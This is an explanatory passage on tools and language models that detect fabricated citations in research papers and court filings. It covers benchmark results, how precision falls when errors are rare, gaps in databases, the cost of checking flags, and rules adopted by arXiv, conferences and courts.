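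| Tool | Problem references flagged (recall) | Sound references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% | 47% |

HalRef flagged sound references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad references in this test. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of the ACL language conferences, which may partly explain the result. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document, so the ranking of the tools could easily change with other papers. But every tool flagged more than a quarter of the sound references. Badalova and Mayr attribute the errors mainly to misread PDFs, gaps in databases and incomplete records.

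Running several of these tools would help less than it seems, because four of the five search Semantic Scholar, Crossref (the main register of DOIs) and OpenAlex. A real work missing from all three is likely to trigger a false alarm in each tool that relies on them.

When fabrications are rare, it is also hard to measure how many a tool misses. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the references that their software had passed and found none invalid, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, 2.2 million references would include about 16,500 invalid ones, compared with the 739 they found.

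### The legal benchmark and its F1 score

Liu and colleagues built a much larger test for court citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 briefs that lawyers had filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. They added 300 language-model summaries of court decisions, and most of the summaries were wrong. The full set has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 contain an error.

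They gave GPT-5 access to web search and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and let it take up to 30 steps per excerpt. It found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without these tools. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software:

| Kind of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Citation that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
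| Case name that does not fit the citation | 100% | 83.8% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented source | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong exact page | 52.8% | 3.6% |

Both models did worst on exact pages, partly because the page numbers for many cases are available only in Westlaw and LexisNexis. About a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, a problem that a more capable model couldn't fix. More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it ran out of steps. It often repeated a failed search instead of moving on.

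The overall results use a score called F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

F1 is high only when both are high. GPT-5's F1 was 55.0%, and its recall was 84.4%, so its precision must have been

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 40.8% for GPT-5, so about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 found fewer errors, with a recall of 62.8%, but its higher precision of 76.1% gave it the better F1 score, 68.8%.

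The scoring is somewhat generous. It counts passages of text rather than citations, and a flag is correct if the flagged passage contains the planted error or lies within it. A model that flagged a whole paragraph could therefore get credit for finding one wrong page number inside it. The recall formula also counts correct flags rather than errors found, so two flags on the same error could count twice and inflate recall.

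Some of the "false alarms" turned out to be real mistakes by the lawyers. One brief cited volume 216 of a law report instead of volume 276. Liu and colleagues found more than ten such slips and corrected their answer key.

### When only 1% of citations are fabricated

About a quarter of the citations in the legal test contain an error (1,107 of 4,499), far more than in ordinary filings, and precision depends heavily on this share. Out of every 1,000 citations in the test, 246 have an error and 754 are correct. GPT-5 finds 208 of the errors. Its precision is 40.8%, so it also raises about 301 false alarms, which means it flags 40% of the correct citations. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.8 flags 6.4% of the correct citations.

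Now suppose a court receives 10,000 citations, and 100 of them (1%) are fabricated:

| Result | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged, out of 100 | 84 | 63 |
| Correct citations flagged, out of 9,900 | About 3,960 | About 640 |
| Precision in the test | 40.8% | 76.1% |
| Precision at 1% | 2.1% | 9.0% |

A clerk who followed up GPT-5's flags would examine nearly 50 citations for each fabrication they found. GPT-5's F1 would fall from 55% to about 4% with no change to the checker. An F1 score from a test full of errors is therefore a poor guide to performance in ordinary work, where errors are rarer.

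The calculation treats each flag as one citation and assumes that the models would raise false alarms as often on real filings as in the test. It also uses recall across all kinds of error as the recall for fabrications, although GPT-5 found every nonexistent case. Correcting GPT-5's recall would raise its precision only from 2.1% to about 2.5%, because the false alarms on the 9,900 correct citations would remain.

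The same checkers are much more useful when there is already reason for suspicion. In a brief where half of the citations are false, about 68% of GPT-5's flags and 91% of Claude Opus 4.8's would be right. A judge who has found one invented case could sensibly run the rest of the brief through such a checker. Both models are old, and current ones may raise fewer false alarms. But when only 1% of citations are false, even a checker that catches all of them would have to flag no more than 1% of correct citations for at least half of its flags to be right.

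### Why a missing record does not prove invention

Many false alarms come from treating a failed search as proof that a work doesn't exist. The appeals briefs that Liu and colleagues collected contained 27,949 different citations, and CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these used a Westlaw or Lexis number, which CourtListener can't match even when it has the case.

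When a database lacks about 10% of real citations, a failed search is weak evidence of fabrication. If 100 of 10,000 citations are fabricated and none of those is in the database, about 1,010 of the 9,900 real ones will be missing too, so a missing citation has only a 9% chance of being fabricated. If the database lacked just one real citation in 1,000, the chance would be 91%. Canada comes closer to that level of coverage because its free database, CanLII, is generally complete for decisions since 2001. A Canadian tribunal could therefore reasonably say that a simple search is enough to check whether a case exists, but an American court can't assume this.

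Models differ in how they handle a missing record. The legal test included 132 correct citations that had no match on CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged about 11%. One of the 132 was *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision with only a Westlaw number. GPT-5 found nothing on CourtListener, then searched the web, found another federal court document that cited the case, and correctly accepted the citation.

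Research papers have the same problem. After a further round of searches, İlter had 138 references that his software still could not find:

| What the "not found" references were | Number |
|---|---|
| Blog posts, reports, theses and similar sources | 57 |
| Real works that he located | 43 |
| Real works missing from the indexes | 13 |
| Real works with a damaged entry | 13 |
| Fabrications | 7 |
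| Real works with an altered title or author name | 2 |
| Unresolved | 3 |

Only 5% were fabrications, so a failed search should lead to another search in the place where the work would have to be. A 2022 paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as part of the 2021 proceedings of OSDI, a computer systems conference. Xu and colleagues went through the complete proceedings and found no such paper. Looking up the cited volume and page of a law report, or asking the supposed author, can also settle whether a work exists.

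### What checking costs

Sixteen people reviewed Xu and colleagues' 2,530 flags over a month. If they had all worked full time, at about 160 hours each, they would have spent about an hour per flag, or three and a half hours for each of the 739 invalid references. The real figures are probably lower, since research assistants usually have other work. The team also checked every flag at least twice, which a journal might not do.

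The time needed to follow up flags depends greatly on who does it. In the test by Badalova and Mayr, Hallucinator flagged 39% of sound references. At that rate, an author with 40 sound references would get about 16 flags. Checking them at five minutes each would take 80 minutes, compared with 200 minutes for the whole list. Even an imprecise tool saves the author time, though it misses some fabrications. A journal with 1,000 such submissions would get nearly 16,000 flags, which would take more than 1,300 hours to check.

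Authors can also clear false alarms fastest, by supplying a copy of the cited work, so it makes sense for journals to run the software when a paper arrives and for authors to respond to the references it flags. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 66 of 94 researchers strongly supported automatic reference checks in submission systems, and three opposed them.

Journals could remove many of the false alarms by asking for structured reference data, as Xu and colleagues recommend. Software would then not have to read PDFs, which caused errors in the first version of İlter's audit.

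In court, the lawyer who files a brief is in the same position as an author. If that lawyer doesn't check the citations, the opponent, law clerks and the judge have to. It is fair to ask opponents to check the citations that matter to the argument, but not every one. A court could run a checker on every filing, but its clerks would have to spend time on false alarms. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, and GPT-5 needed 15 steps on average for an excerpt that typically had two citations.

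Checking citations is hardest for people without a lawyer, because commercial databases may charge them up to $100 per search. Liu and colleagues argue that if courts only keep raising penalties, these litigants may have to give up AI, even though they stand to gain the most from it. The researchers recommend that courts explain how to verify citations and that the public get free access to case law, which would also make automatic checks more accurate.

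### Rules at arXiv, conferences and courts

arXiv has one of the strictest penalties in research. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors would face a one-year ban over "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". According to 404 Media, his examples included hallucinated references and leftover comments from a chatbot. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this enforces existing policy and is not a new rule.

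arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It normally holds all co-authors responsible, except for very large collaborations, which it trusts to identify the member at fault. Suspended authors can ask to return after a year. Some must then submit only work that has passed peer review, typically for their next three papers.

The high standard of proof is needed because of false alarms. Even if a checker wrongly flagged only 1% of real references, about a third of papers with 40 real references would get at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The standard also means the rule might not apply to the altered Self-Refine entry alone, since such errors can have other causes. Several invented references in one paper would be much stronger evidence.

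Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale. Sigurðsson said that the growing number of papers held back for review puts a major strain on staff and volunteer moderators. He said that testing and installing tools is a bigger problem than a lack of them, because each stays useful only briefly as AI changes and authors adapt. He gave no figures for suspensions or for any change in the number of false references, so it is too early to say whether the ban deters anyone.

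Conferences have also tightened their rules. The chairs of ICLR 2026 warned authors about fabricated citations, and ACL 2026 issued a statement on rejecting papers that contain them. ACL's check of the final versions of accepted papers is good evidence that a conference can catch fabricated citations that its reviewers missed, but it doesn't show that the threat of rejection changes what authors submit. Testing that would require using the same method to check submissions from before and after the rule.

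American courts mostly rely on lawyers' existing duty to check what they sign, and some also require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. Florida's Supreme Court went further in May 2026, amending the state's court rules to require filings to include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library. The rule makes it hard for anyone to claim they didn't know they had to check. But the lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* signed filings that nobody had verified, and people can add another assurance just as carelessly.

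Penalties have had no clear effect on the number of cases so far. Judges have raised penalties because, as one federal court in Indiana put it, "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct", but Liu and colleagues found that cases kept increasing through 2025. The apparent fall during 2026 may be due more to better AI models and tools, as Charlotin suggests, than to penalties.
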